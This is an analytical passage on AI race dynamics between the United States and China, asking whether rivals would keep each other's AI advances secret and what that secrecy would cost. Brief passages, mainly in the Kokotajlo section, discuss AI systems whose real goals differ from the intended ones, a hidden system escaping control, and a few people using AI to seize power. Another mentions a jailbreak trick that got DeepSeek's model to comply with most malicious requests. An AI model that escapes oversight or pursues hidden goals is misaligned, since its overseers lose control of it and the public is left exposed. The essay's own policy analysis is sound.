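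An attacker would risk little by sabotaging a rival that neither complained nor retaliated. Mueller warns that threats of retaliation may do little to deter an attacker who expects to remain hidden, though he adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less. But small attacks can add up. Four that each delayed a project by three months would delay it by a year if the delays didn't overlap. The attacker might also misread the victim's silence, as Washington did with the U-2 flights.

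### Races in which safety suffers

Rivals could also harm each other without any attack, by racing so hard that the winner deploys a dangerous system. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential model of such a race in 2016, with the surprising result that the danger could rise when competitors learned more about one another's capabilities. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 draft by Emery, Park and Trager, presents a more general model in which this is true only under certain conditions.

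The model has two players, which may be states or companies. Each has a capability drawn at random from a range that both players know, and each chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a player down, so its performance is its capability minus its safety. The better performer is more likely to win the race and deploy its system. The system works with a probability equal to the winner's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster that leaves both players with nothing. If it works, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 minus enmity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much each player minds losing to the other.

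Emery and colleagues compare three information settings:

- unknown, in which neither player knows even its own capability
- private, in which each knows its own capability but not its rival's
- public, in which each knows both.

An example with invented numbers shows what difference these make. Suppose the better performer always wins, enmity is 0.8, and capability ranges from 0 to 2. One player has a capability of 1.4 and the other 1.3.

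In the public setting, both sides know the laggard can win by being slightly less careful than the leader, so both cut back on safety. Since a loser keeps only 0.2 of the value of a safe result, the laggard keeps cutting until its safety is a fifth of the leader's, below which it would rather lose. The leader can still win while being safer than the laggard by up to 0.1, the gap in their capabilities. The leader's safety is therefore the gap divided by enmity, or 0.1 / 0.8 = 0.125, which makes the chance of disaster 87.5 percent.

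If the laggard's capability is 0.4, the gap is 1. The laggard would then have to give up safety altogether just to draw level, so the leader can be completely safe and still win, and the chance of disaster is zero.

In the private setting, the leader can't tell which of these races it is in. Its best choice is its own capability divided by one plus enmity, or 1.4 / 1.8 = 0.78, so the chance of disaster is 22 percent in both races.

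| Capabilities | Chance of disaster, private | Chance of disaster, public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 and 1.3 | 22% | 87.5% |
| 1.4 and 0.4 | 22% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs from 0 to 2 | 27% | 35% |
| Average over all pairs from 0 to 1 | 63% | 59% |

The first two rows show that players cut more corners when they learn they are close in capability, and fewer when they learn they are far apart. The average effect depends on the range of capabilities. When they run from 0 to 2, revealing them makes the race more dangerous, as Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found. When they run from 0 to 1, revealing them makes the race slightly safer, because many of the winners when capabilities are private are weak players who cut corners for fear of losing.

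In the unknown setting, both players in the 0 to 2 example would choose complete safety. Emery and colleagues find that this setting is never more dangerous than the other two, because a player that doesn't know how capable it is can't tell whether cutting corners would benefit it. This setting is the least realistic of the three, since a laboratory usually has some idea of what it can do.

Their main innovation is to add luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance almost guarantees victory, and they think an AI race would be decisive if progress came mainly from adding computing power to known methods. Luck would count for more if progress depended on discovering new methods. As luck counts for more, cutting corners helps less, and players who know they are far apart quickly become safer. In the simulation they plot, the public setting is more dangerous than the private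 one only when decisiveness is above about 6. At that level, a lead of 0.1 in performance wins about 65 percent of the time. They also find that the danger grows if the loser's system can cause a disaster too, partly because losers tend to be laggards who took more risks.

*Racing to Ruin*, a newer model by researchers at MIT and Columbia, examines when two competing firms would stop scaling up a technology that raises the risk of a shared disaster (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 468*). Neither firm knows whether its rival, on seeing it stop, would stop too. If trust is low, they race until the disaster happens. At intermediate levels of trust, they may stop at once or race until the disaster, and better monitoring can at first make stopping less likely. This is because a firm that will soon find out whether its rival has stopped is tempted to wait for proof before stopping itself.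 Early stopping becomes stable again once detection is fast enough.

The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* is more pessimistic about what knowledge can achieve. In its account, Washington and Beijing already understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first, so each has an incentive to launch an unfinished system.

### What rivals know and what everyone else knows

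These models vary what the rivals know about each other, while Carson varies what outside audiences know once the rivals have found out. The models are therefore not evidence about Carson's theory. Even if they show that learning about capabilities makes races safer or more dangerous, that doesn't settle whether rivals are wise to keep what they learn from outside audiences.

The word "public" can mislead here, because Emery and colleagues use it for any situation in which the players know each other's capabilities, including one in which espionage makes secrets impossible to keep. By that definition, the Soviet role in the Korean air war was public by the spring of 1951, even though most newspaper readers had never heard of it. If Truman had announced it on the radio, nothing in a model of this kind would have changed. Carson's claim is about the effect of such an announcement, so the models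 neither confirm nor refute it.

Other arguments about transparency in AI have the same limit. In her chapter of the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that uncertainty about rivals' capabilities and intentions is the main source of danger before AGI arrives, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Two governments could remove much of that uncertainty between themselves without telling their publics anything. In the same collection, Vaynman and Volpe use "collusion" to mean a cartel of leading states and companies that would set standards to keep military AI distinguishable from civilian AI. These standards are meant to make military capabilities easier to observe, which has little to do with keeping a rival's secrets.

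The three settings also leave out the most likely result of spying, in which one side knows both capabilities and the other knows only its own. If the better-informed government published what it had found, its rival would learn that it had been watched. Another laboratory that had thought itself hopelessly behind might discover that it was close, and in the model that discovery makes players cut corners.

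Domestic pressure could raise enmity in the race model. Emery and colleagues treat enmity as fixed, but a government whose public is watching the race may have more to lose by coming second. Suppose both governments know that the gap in capability is 0.4. If enmity is 0.5, the leading state's safety is 0.4 / 0.5 = 0.8 and the chance of disaster is 20 percent. If publicity raises enmity to 0.8, the leading state's safety falls to 0.5 and the chance of disaster rises to 50 percent. The race becomes much more dangerous even though the rivals have learned nothing new about each other, as Carson's argument would lead us to expect.

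The result depends entirely on the assumption that publicity raises enmity, but publicity might lower it. News of a powerful system in a rival's laboratory could frighten people into demanding talks or a slower pace at home, and a leader who came second in a race that voters disliked might suffer little politically. If publicity reduced enmity from 0.5 to 0.4, the leader in the example could be completely safe and the risk would vanish. The experiments on denied attacks can't show whether publicity would raise or lower enmity here, because their respondents read about sunken tankers, which call for a different kind of response than a rival's new model does.

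## Whether the conditions for silence hold between the United States and China

To keep a rival's secret, a government must have discovered it, have some confidence that nobody else will publish it, and have reason to fear what would happen if it became public. Events in 2025 and 2026 give some evidence of how far the United States and China meet these conditions.

### What each side can see

The most advanced AI models are built in data centres that use a great deal of electricity and tens of thousands of specialised chips. A rival can watch the buildings, the power supply, the chip orders and the movements of well-known researchers. *The Manhattan Trap* therefore argues that the United States probably could not hide from China how close it was to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly outperforms people at nearly all mental tasks. Even the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic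 bombs, failed to keep key information from the Soviet Union.

Nobody can tell from the size of a data centre what the models inside it can do. According to AI Frontiers, American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and wrongly conclude that it was surging ahead in AI, or they might miss a powerful new model design because it did not need many more chips.

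Something like the second mistake may have happened in January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that reasons through a problem in steps before answering. By the company's own figures, R1 cost far less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Yet DeepSeek had put a preview online in November 2024, and in December it had published a detailed report on V3, the model from which it built R1. If American intelligence missed this, it missed public information, so the episode is weak evidence about its ability to find what a company wants to hide.

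The advances that would worry a rival most may leave no trace outside the company, because a model that does most of a laboratory's research can run on the same chips as one that answers customers' questions. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that a rival might misjudge how dangerous a system was even if its owner developed it in the open. They also see no clear line that a rival would recognise, because progress can come in small steps. A reply posted under their article, defending the deterrence scheme of Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), suggests drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. The reply predicts that this stage would last for months, long enough for a rival to notice and interfere. MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, however, calls the red lines for AI development unclear and unmonitorable. Modern War Institute's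 *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* also questions the common assumption that great powers would see a rival approaching the critical threshold.

To learn what an unreleased model can do, a government probably needs a spy or a hacker inside the company. AI Frontiers argues that this is easier for China, because security at American laboratories is lax and the Chinese state can watch its own citizens more closely. Some Chinese companies publish their models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), which gives Washington some help, but only after a model is released. In January 2026 an American jury convicted a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, of economic espionage, though most of what he took concerned chips and data-centre software.

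*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of a strategy game in which people played governments and AI companies. Theft of model weights or algorithmic secrets was one of the most common events. This is evidence of what players think a government would do. The account is based on the recollections of the three people who ran the games.

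A government that wants to collude with its rival can't keep the visible signs of a big project secret, because newspapers can buy satellite pictures of a data centre as easily as spies can. It could keep secret what its spies learn inside a laboratory, but that information is much harder to get. If Chinese intelligence is better at getting it, Beijing will face the choice between silence and exposure more often than Washington will.

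### How long a secret would last

AI companies often announce what they have achieved, sometimes long before they sell it, and they have good reason to because they need investors and recruits. In July 2025 OpenAI said that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard on the problems of the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that good for many months. If a foreign intelligence service had discovered the model in June, it would have had a secret to keep for a few weeks at most.

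Employees also talk. In November 2023 Reuters reported that researchers at OpenAI had warned the company's board about a discovery called Q*. Later reports linked this work to o1, which OpenAI released ten months after the Reuters story.

Insiders at Chinese AI companies talk to the press too. On 26 November 2026 Reuters reported, from unnamed sources, that the next flagship model from the Chinese developer Zhipu was behind schedule. According to VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026), one source said that new American restrictions could push its release into 2027. According to the same Reuters report, in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), another developer, Moonshot, expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to a year or more if it loses its overseas computing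 power. Release dates are less sensitive than breakthroughs, but these were still plans for unreleased products.

Outside testers add to the number of people who know. Some companies let government institutes in Britain and the United States examine their models before release, so an allied government may know about an American system before the public does. Carson's condition about other states therefore matters too, although an ally that depends on this access has a reason to keep quiet.

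Disclosure laws have a more mixed effect. California's law on advanced AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a report when they release a new model. They must also give state officials summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use only internally. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, so the law gives officials some knowledge of unpublicized progress without making it public. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

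The chance that a secret system is revealed can grow quickly. As an invented example, suppose that each month there is a 5 percent chance that an employee tells the press about the system, a 5 percent chance that an investor, supplier or customer does, and a 2 percent chance that a tester or regulator does. The chance that the news gets out is then 22 percent over two months and 52 percent over six. It passes 40 percent, the point at which silence stopped being worthwhile in the first example of the silence model, during the fifth month.

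Silence about a company's AI model would therefore probably last only months, while the secret of the Soviet pilots had to last more than two years. A few months could still be valuable if leaders used them to agree on a response before the public found out. A secret military or intelligence project might stay hidden much longer, since it has no customers to attract and its staff risk prison if they talk.

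There is also less of a pretence to protect. In Korea both governments could act as though they were not fighting each other, whereas both now say openly that they are competing in AI. President Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States was the world leader in "superintelligence" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). His administration now uses that word for AI in general. A government that revealed another of its rival's advances would therefore not break any shared pretence that the two were not competing. Espionage and sabotage are different, because governments still deny them.

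### Who is pressing for speed

In a Gallup survey of about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025, 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent wanted it to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules. The Pew Research Center found the same year that half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021.

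But 79 percent of respondents in the Gallup survey also thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. People can hold both views comfortably while their country is ahead, but they would have to choose between them if they learned of a secret Chinese breakthrough. No poll seems to have tested which they would choose.

The pressure for speed comes more clearly from officials and companies. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) describes how both use the race with China to argue against regulation. Vice President Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that too much regulation could kill the AI industry. A month later, OpenAI warned the government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake the United States by 2030. That May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and supporters said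 the country would lose the race without it. The Senate then removed the ban 99 to 1, so legislators were much less united behind speed than the rhetoric suggested.

Company leaders don't all want the same thing either. In a September 2026 essay, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a global slowdown, which he said would require China's cooperation. He also said a Chinese lead would be a grave danger and asked Washington to keep its restrictions on chip sales, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development* (2026). Trump replied the next day that "whoever wins AI, wins" and that the United States was ahead.

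These hawks fit Carson's theory poorly, because many of them don't rely on the press for information. The officials read intelligence reports, and the companies study their Chinese competitors as part of their business. Keeping a Chinese advance out of the press would deprive them of a public argument to use when they need votes in Congress, but they would still press for speed in private.

Evidence about pressure inside China is thinner. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. However, online samples in China lean towards educated people in cities, and people who like AI products don't necessarily want to race the United States. Local officials may be a more important source of pressure. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI,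 computing power and electric vehicles. He was restraining officials who wanted growth and investment, and who would probably want them regardless of what an American laboratory had secretly built.

Some people in the Chinese system are closer to Carson's hawks. On the day Amodei published his essay, a top Chinese security official published one accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere. The state-run newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposals a Cold War playbook. But Beijing can tone down its own press, so these articles are better evidence of what the leadership allows people to say than of pressure it cannot resist.

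If the American public does favour caution, publicity may strengthen Americans who want to stop rather than those who want to escalate, which would reverse one of the theory's premises. By publishing news of a secret American system, Beijing might frighten American voters into demanding limits on the company that built it, which would slow China's main competitor.

The effect would probably depend on whose progress became public. News about an American system would draw attention to the dangers of AI, and news about a Chinese one to the danger of China. Washington would then have more reason than Beijing to fear exposure of either country's progress. Beijing would also struggle to get Americans to believe its accusation, because they would suspect its motives. The same claim from a former employee of the accused company would have far more effect.

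DeepSeek's release is the nearest thing to a test of how Americans react to a surprise from China. On 27 January 2025 the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss for any company to that date. Trump called the release a wake-up call for American industry, commentators compared it to Sputnik, and within days Senator Josh Hawley introduced a bill to cut off American cooperation with China on AI. But Trump had already announced Stargate, a private plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres, six days before Nvidia's fall. The publicity gave people who already wanted a race a better argument, but most of the public showed no sign of demanding one.

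### Shared fear and the price of losing

Both governments say that AI needs careful handling. In November 2026, Xi told Trump that their countries should coordinate to keep AI always under human control (Global Times, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*, 2026). US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Biden and Xi had said something similar about the use of nuclear weapons two years earlier. The two countries had also already agreed in September 2026 to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

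A government can, however, fear AI without thinking that a race would hurt both sides. Trump said in Shenzhen that "we have to be careful", but in the same speech he opposed any international rules that would control or stifle the technology. He had told reporters in July that he did not want restrictions that would leave the United States second to China. Judging by his public statements, he thinks losing the race would be worse than running it.

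*The Manhattan Trap* gives an example of how a government can accept that racing is dangerous and still race. In it, the United States is about to build a superintelligence and believes there is a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build one. It considers that outcome just as bad, because China will either lose control too or dominate the United States. A government that puts its own survival first will choose the 10 percent risk. If news of Chinese progress raised the 20 percent estimate to 40 percent, that government would accept a risk of almost 40 percent from its own system.

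The paper argues that mutual restraint would still be better for both countries, and that each would race only if it expected the other to. If so, both governments fear a race but don't trust each other enough to hold back. The rivals Carson studied in the Korean War needed little trust, because each could see from day to day that the other was keeping to the limits.

It is also unclear whether either side would accept losing. China has lived with an American lead for years without attacking anyone's data centres. But Wildeford and Delaney put that lead at only about six months when they wrote, and a country six months behind has not necessarily lost for good. The prospect of permanent defeat could change China's behaviour, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025). In the sessions that Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe, the losing side often used force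 to stop the winner deploying its system. Wildeford and Delaney think the United States may be unwilling to give up a possible bid for dominance.

Schuessler's objection about stakes applies more strongly to AI than to the wars in Carson's book, which the major powers could tolerate losing. If leaders come to believe that the loser in AI will never recover, the shared interest in restraint that makes silence sensible may disappear just when the secrets become most dangerous. If they don't, the race looks more like an ordinary contest over technology, and they have less to fear from publicity.

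### What the two governments have done

Few of the episodes so far gave either government a real chance to collude.

| Episode | Response | Exposure, silence or neither |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek releases R1, January 2025 | American officials react to a public product | Neither |
| Claims that DeepSeek copied American models, from January 2025 | American officials make the accusation in public | Exposure |
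| American tests of DeepSeek's models, September 2025 | The government publishes the results | Neither |
| Chip smuggling to China, December 2025 | American prosecutors announce charges and guilty pleas | Exposure |
| Anthropic's Mythos, August 2026 | Chinese officials express worry without giving their names | Neither |
| Large-scale copying by six Chinese companies, 2026 | Private complaint in July, public accusation in September | Exposure |

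DeepSeek published R1 itself, so Washington could not have kept the model secret, but it could have stayed silent about how the company trained it. Instead, on 28 January 2025, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, said on television that there was substantial evidence that DeepSeek had used distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of another. The accusation was hostile, but it may also have been reassuring, since a rival seems less formidable if it relied on copying.

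American evaluations of Chinese models had a similar use. In September 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American ones in performance and security. When testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. DeepSeek had already published these models, so anyone could have run such tests. Publicising a rival's weaknesses serves the government's commercial interests and is less likely to cause alarm than publicising the rival's strengths.

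Prosecutors routinely make smugglers' activities public because criminal cases go through open courts. On 8 December 2025 the Justice Department announced it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of advanced Nvidia chips to China and elsewhere. On the same day Trump said he would let Nvidia sell the H200, one of the types of chip involved, to approved Chinese customers. In this case, publicity about a rival's misconduct did not force a leader to get tougher.

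The Chinese reaction to Mythos, a family of Anthropic models with strong hacking abilities, looks a little more like the restraint in Carson's cases. According to The Business Times' *China is getting more anxious about Mythos ahead of Trump-Xi meeting*, officials in Beijing worried in August 2026 that someone could use the models as a weapon against China. They said so only through unnamed people, who added that Beijing was planning no immediate action against American developers. Beijing wanted a fairly warm atmosphere for Xi's visit to the United States on 24 September, so it played down the threat to avoid a quarrel. But Anthropic had announced the models, so this restraint did not keep anything secret. Beijing may also have lacked good options, because Anthropic does not operate in China and sanctions would have had little effect on it.

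The dispute over distillation is the best test, since it involves conduct that Chinese companies tried to hide. It began privately in July 2026, when American officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators at meetings in Chengdu. The meetings went unreported until November, when Khaleej Times' *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carried a Reuters account. The Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against theft, but promised nothing specific. On 23 July Bessent threatened on social media to impose sanctions over what he called covert distillation attacks, so the Americans were not keeping China's secret while they talked.

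Washington named the companies in early September, about two weeks before Xi's visit. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (Zhipu's international name) of taking billions of tokens, the fragments of text that models produce, over millions of requests. The agencies said the companies had used a grey market of intermediaries to get around regional restrictions. They also listed which American models each company had used, and said that Moonshot had trained its Kimi K3 on significant amounts of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. VOA notes that Moonshot has denied that K3's gains came from distillation and attributed them to changes in the model's design.

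This is plainly exposure, and the conditions for silence were mostly missing. American companies had already made the same accusations, and the evidence came largely from activity on their own systems. Chinese researchers had published some of their methods. In November 2024, for example, a team at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published a paper explaining how it selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train an Alibaba model. The agencies also had a reason to go public, because they wanted companies to recognise the methods and share information about them.

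The agencies wrote, however, that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a milder charge than acting on the government's orders. That wording would let a Chinese leader discipline a few companies without admitting that the state had stolen anything. Carson would recognise the value of that distinction, although the agencies may only have been reporting how much they knew.

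Exposure did not lead to a spiral of escalation either. As of October, Washington had not put the companies on its Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms (Zhou 2026, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*). In November it did restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips abroad, and Beijing objected. Nvidia's chief executive had also just resigned over a scandal involving an alleged Chinese spy. Yet Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen days later on friendly terms (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Two leaders who wanted good relations kept them despite considerable publicity. But copying a product is much less provocative than shooting down pilots, so this is weak evidence about how they would react if sabotage, or a system that threatened one country's survival, were exposed.

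Successful collusion would not appear in the table, so its absence there does not show that none is happening. A lack of accusations is not evidence of collusion either. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50 percent chance that China has not detected some secret American system, a 30 percent chance that it has and is quietly copying it, and a 20 percent chance that it has and is staying silent to prevent alarm. Beijing would say nothing in all three cases, so a year without an accusation leaves the chance of collusion at 20 percent.

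China is willing to accuse the United States of hacking when it suits. In October 2025 its Ministry of State Security publicly accused the US National Security Agency of attacking the centre that keeps China's official time. So if China has found an American AI secret and kept quiet, its silence is probably deliberate. To know the reason, historians would need a document as frank as the one Kissinger wrote about Israel's bomb in 1969. No such document about AI has come to light in either country.

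## What silence would cost, and private disclosure as an alternative

If Washington and Beijing kept quiet about each other's AI advances, much of the harm would fall on people who had no part in the decision. If Chinese intelligence discovered a dangerous system inside an American company and Beijing said nothing, Beijing might get a calmer rivalry, but Americans would lose a chance to hear about the system from someone the company doesn't control. Unlike the airmen over the Yalu, who at least knew whom they were fighting, most of the people an unsafe AI system could harm would not know it existed.

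### Fewer people to catch a mistake

The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo argues in detail against secret development in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*. He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He is writing about companies that hide their own work, but a rival that found out and kept quiet would help hide it.

Kokotajlo guesses that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after it first exists. He expects them to hide AGI for longer, while using it to automate their research and build stronger systems. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up and an order to stop. He also expects them to tell the White House, because a president who first heard of the project from a whistleblower might shut it down, whereas one who already shared the secret would see the whistleblower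 as a traitor.

A few dozen people would then have to check whether the system could be trusted, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would decide which warnings to act on. The White House would hesitate to consult outside scientists, since any of them could leak the secret. Kokotajlo thinks this group would most likely end up trusting systems whose real goals differed from the intended ones. If the systems did work as intended, the same few people would control them and might use them to take over the government, or just to avoid a trial for earlier recklessness.

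He estimates that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. An invented example shows how much that might help. If each reviewer has a 2 percent chance of finding a particular flaw, 30 independent reviewers will find it 45 percent of the time and 300 will almost always find it. But reviewers who use the same methods tend to miss the same things. If current methods can't detect half of all such flaws, 30 reviewers will find about 23 percent of the total and 300 about 50 percent, so ten times as many people would only roughly double the success rate.

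Kokotajlo wants companies to publish their best internal test results once their systems pass a set level. He also wants them to give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model still in use internally. Companies would publish a "safety case", a document explaining why they think they are not endangering the public, and employees could criticise it openly. They would keep the model weights secret to keep them from terrorists. He says he is less confident in these remedies than in his account of the problem.

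A commenter on the essay doubts that publicity would spread power more widely, arguing that a government that understood what the system could do would take control of it or subvert any democratic process the developers set up. That may be right about who ends up in charge, but it doesn't weaken the argument about mistakes, because outsiders could still help find them.

### What voters lose

Winter-Levy asks how we should judge democratic leaders who deceive the public out of a reasonable desire to avoid a wider war, and leaves the question open. The Korean War shows why the question is hard. The war was a leading issue when Americans elected a new president in November 1952, but most voters didn't know that American airmen had been fighting Soviet pilots for two years. Had they known, some might have voted to get out and others to hit back. Congress has the constitutional power to declare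 war, but it could not openly debate the fighting with the Soviets.

In the government's defence, those voters also had an overwhelming interest in avoiding a world war, and many, if asked in advance, would probably have agreed that a president may keep quiet to prevent one. But nobody asked them, and the officials who decide that news is too dangerous to publish are often the ones it would embarrass.

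The political theorist Dennis Thompson offers a partial answer in *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), arguing that a government may keep particular matters secret only if citizens and their representatives can openly debate whether that secrecy is justified. A legislature could, for example, let officials withhold news of a rival's weapon for a year and then require them to justify doing so. Tacit collusion does badly by this standard because it has no written rule to debate and no date by which anyone must explain it.

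The defence is even weaker for AI. Voters who learn about a secret air war years later can at least judge the people responsible. If a hidden AI system escaped control, or let a small group take power, voters might never be able to do that.

Silence could also make the eventual shock larger. Suppose a laboratory makes four advances, each of which would cause 1 unit of surprise. If alarm grows in proportion to surprise, the total is the same whether the advances are announced together or separately. If it grows with the square of surprise, four separate announcements cause 4 units of alarm, while announcing all four together causes 16. Leaders would also have to answer for the concealment when they most needed people's trust. But regular publication does not guarantee calm, since investors panicked all at once over DeepSeek even though it had published its work in stages.

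### Whether announcements make rivals race harder

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness because he thought it would intensify a race that someone would win by cutting corners on safety or by using AGI aggressively to seize power. He now thinks the rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that a serious slowdown would need international coordination. He also expects the Chinese government to find out anyway, as Moscow learned of the Manhattan Project while Congress did not.

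Kokotajlo's essay starts from the same situation as Carson's theory, in which the rival government knows and the public doesn't. Kokotajlo expects people to respond to the news by examining the developers' decisions, while Carson's theory predicts that hawks would use it to demand a faster programme.

Sputnik is the best evidence for the hawks. American intelligence had judged by March 1957 that the Soviet Union could launch a satellite that year, but this had little effect on spending. NASA was created partly because of the alarm after the launch that October, and by 1966 it took more than 4 percent of the federal budget. Most of that growth followed President Kennedy's decision to aim for the Moon, which he announced six weeks after Yuri Gagarin's highly publicized orbit of the Earth. The United States had not been racing as hard as it could, and public events sped it up more than secret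 intelligence had.

Governments probably aren't racing as hard as they can in AI either. AsiaOne reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the best it could buy under licence, because it was trying to build its own. Bessent had reason to play down Chinese progress, but a government racing as hard as possible might well have bought all the H200s it could while developing its own chips.

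Kokotajlo's claim fits companies better. Investors pay for most American AI research and already follow it closely, so an alarming announcement would change less than it did for a space programme that depended on Congress. Publicity could still make a large difference to the money and powers that only a government can provide. On the technical side, Kokotajlo's answer is that most of the information in safety arguments and test results is either already known to Beijing or would not help it go faster.

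### Uncertainty between governments

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the RAND collection, sees uncertainty between rivals as the main danger in the "pre-AGI zone", her term for the period before AGI arrives. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others feel less safe. The problem is worst when nobody can tell defensive steps from offensive ones. Kreps thinks such uncertainty led to repeated crises between Washington and Moscow from 1945 to 1962, and that AI is harder to observe than missiles because progress lies in code, data and private computing clusters.

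She would therefore move through this period quickly, and openly enough for the main governments and leading companies to track one another's test results and the scale of their training runs. She also hopes AGI, which she expects in 15 to 30 years, could help rivals forecast each other's reactions in a crisis.

In the same collection, Miles Brundage argues that unbridled competition is the danger, because companies and countries in a hurry cut corners on safety. Some invented numbers illustrate his disagreement with Kreps. Suppose each month in the pre-AGI zone carries a 1 percent chance of a disastrous crisis. The chance of at least one is then 70 percent over ten years and 45 percent over five, so speed looks attractive. But if haste doubles the monthly risk to 2 percent, the five-year chance rises to 70 percent. Better information that cut the monthly risk from 1 percent to 0.5 percent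 would lower the ten-year chance to 45 percent without any hurry. On these numbers, the openness Kreps proposes is worth having even if Brundage is right about speed.

Two governments could share such information privately, but some of it would get out. Anyone can read published evaluations, which are one of the signals Kreps lists, and leading companies have many employees who might leak information. Kreps dislikes secrecy and thinks countries should plan for AGI openly.

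She also concedes that a state that opens up while its rival keeps hiding may end up worse off, and that China might prefer to hide. She proposes moving in small steps that each side can verify. Even then, private knowledge won't always calm rivals, since they may cut more corners if they discover they are nearly even.

### Telling some people and not others

Washington and Moscow exchanged dangerous information in confidence during the Cold War. In 1971 they agreed to notify each other at once of any accidental or unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon. Under a 1972 agreement, their navies raised complaints about dangerous manoeuvres with each other's attachés and at annual meetings. Sean Lynn-Jones called the naval agreement "a quiet success" in a 1985 article. Both sides avoided many public quarrels, as they would have through tacit collusion, but had to guess much less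 about what the other would tolerate. The agreements themselves were public, so legislators could debate them without hearing about every incident.

A government can also tell its own legislators and nobody else. American presidents may limit their reports on the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. A similar practice for surveillance shows how little this can achieve. In 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller, one of the few members briefed on a secret National Security Agency programme, wrote to Vice President Cheney that he was "neither a technician nor an attorney" and could not fully evaluate the programme without consulting his staff or outside experts. A legislator briefed in confidence on a new AI system would have the same difficulty.

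A regulator with its own engineers would do better, as long as companies had to report to it and it could stop them. It might still share the government's wish to stay ahead.

Another option is to delay publication. Security researchers who find a flaw in a program often tell its maker first and the public later. Google's Project Zero normally gives the maker 90 days to fix the flaw. A government that found a dangerous AI system abroad could similarly tell its own legislators and the rival at once, and the public three months later. Leaders would have time to agree on a response, and officials couldn't hide their own failings for long.

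A three-month delay could be too long, however, if the system was speeding up research. If research ran at four times the usual pace, the delay would conceal a year's progress. Kokotajlo's rule avoids this because a test score, rather than a date, triggers publication. Either rule would need someone outside the government to enforce it, or officials would put off publication whenever the news was awkward.

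### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China have begun to build a confidential link of their own. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two countries held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations shortly before Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* says Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the dialogue. Neither man runs an intelligence service or a weapons programme, which probably limits what they could tell each other about hidden projects.

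*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes two slightly different accounts of the September summit's results. The White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with the next exchange by November, and a communication channel for "SI incidents". China's State Council called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" and said the next exchange would be in November and the channel was for AI incidents.

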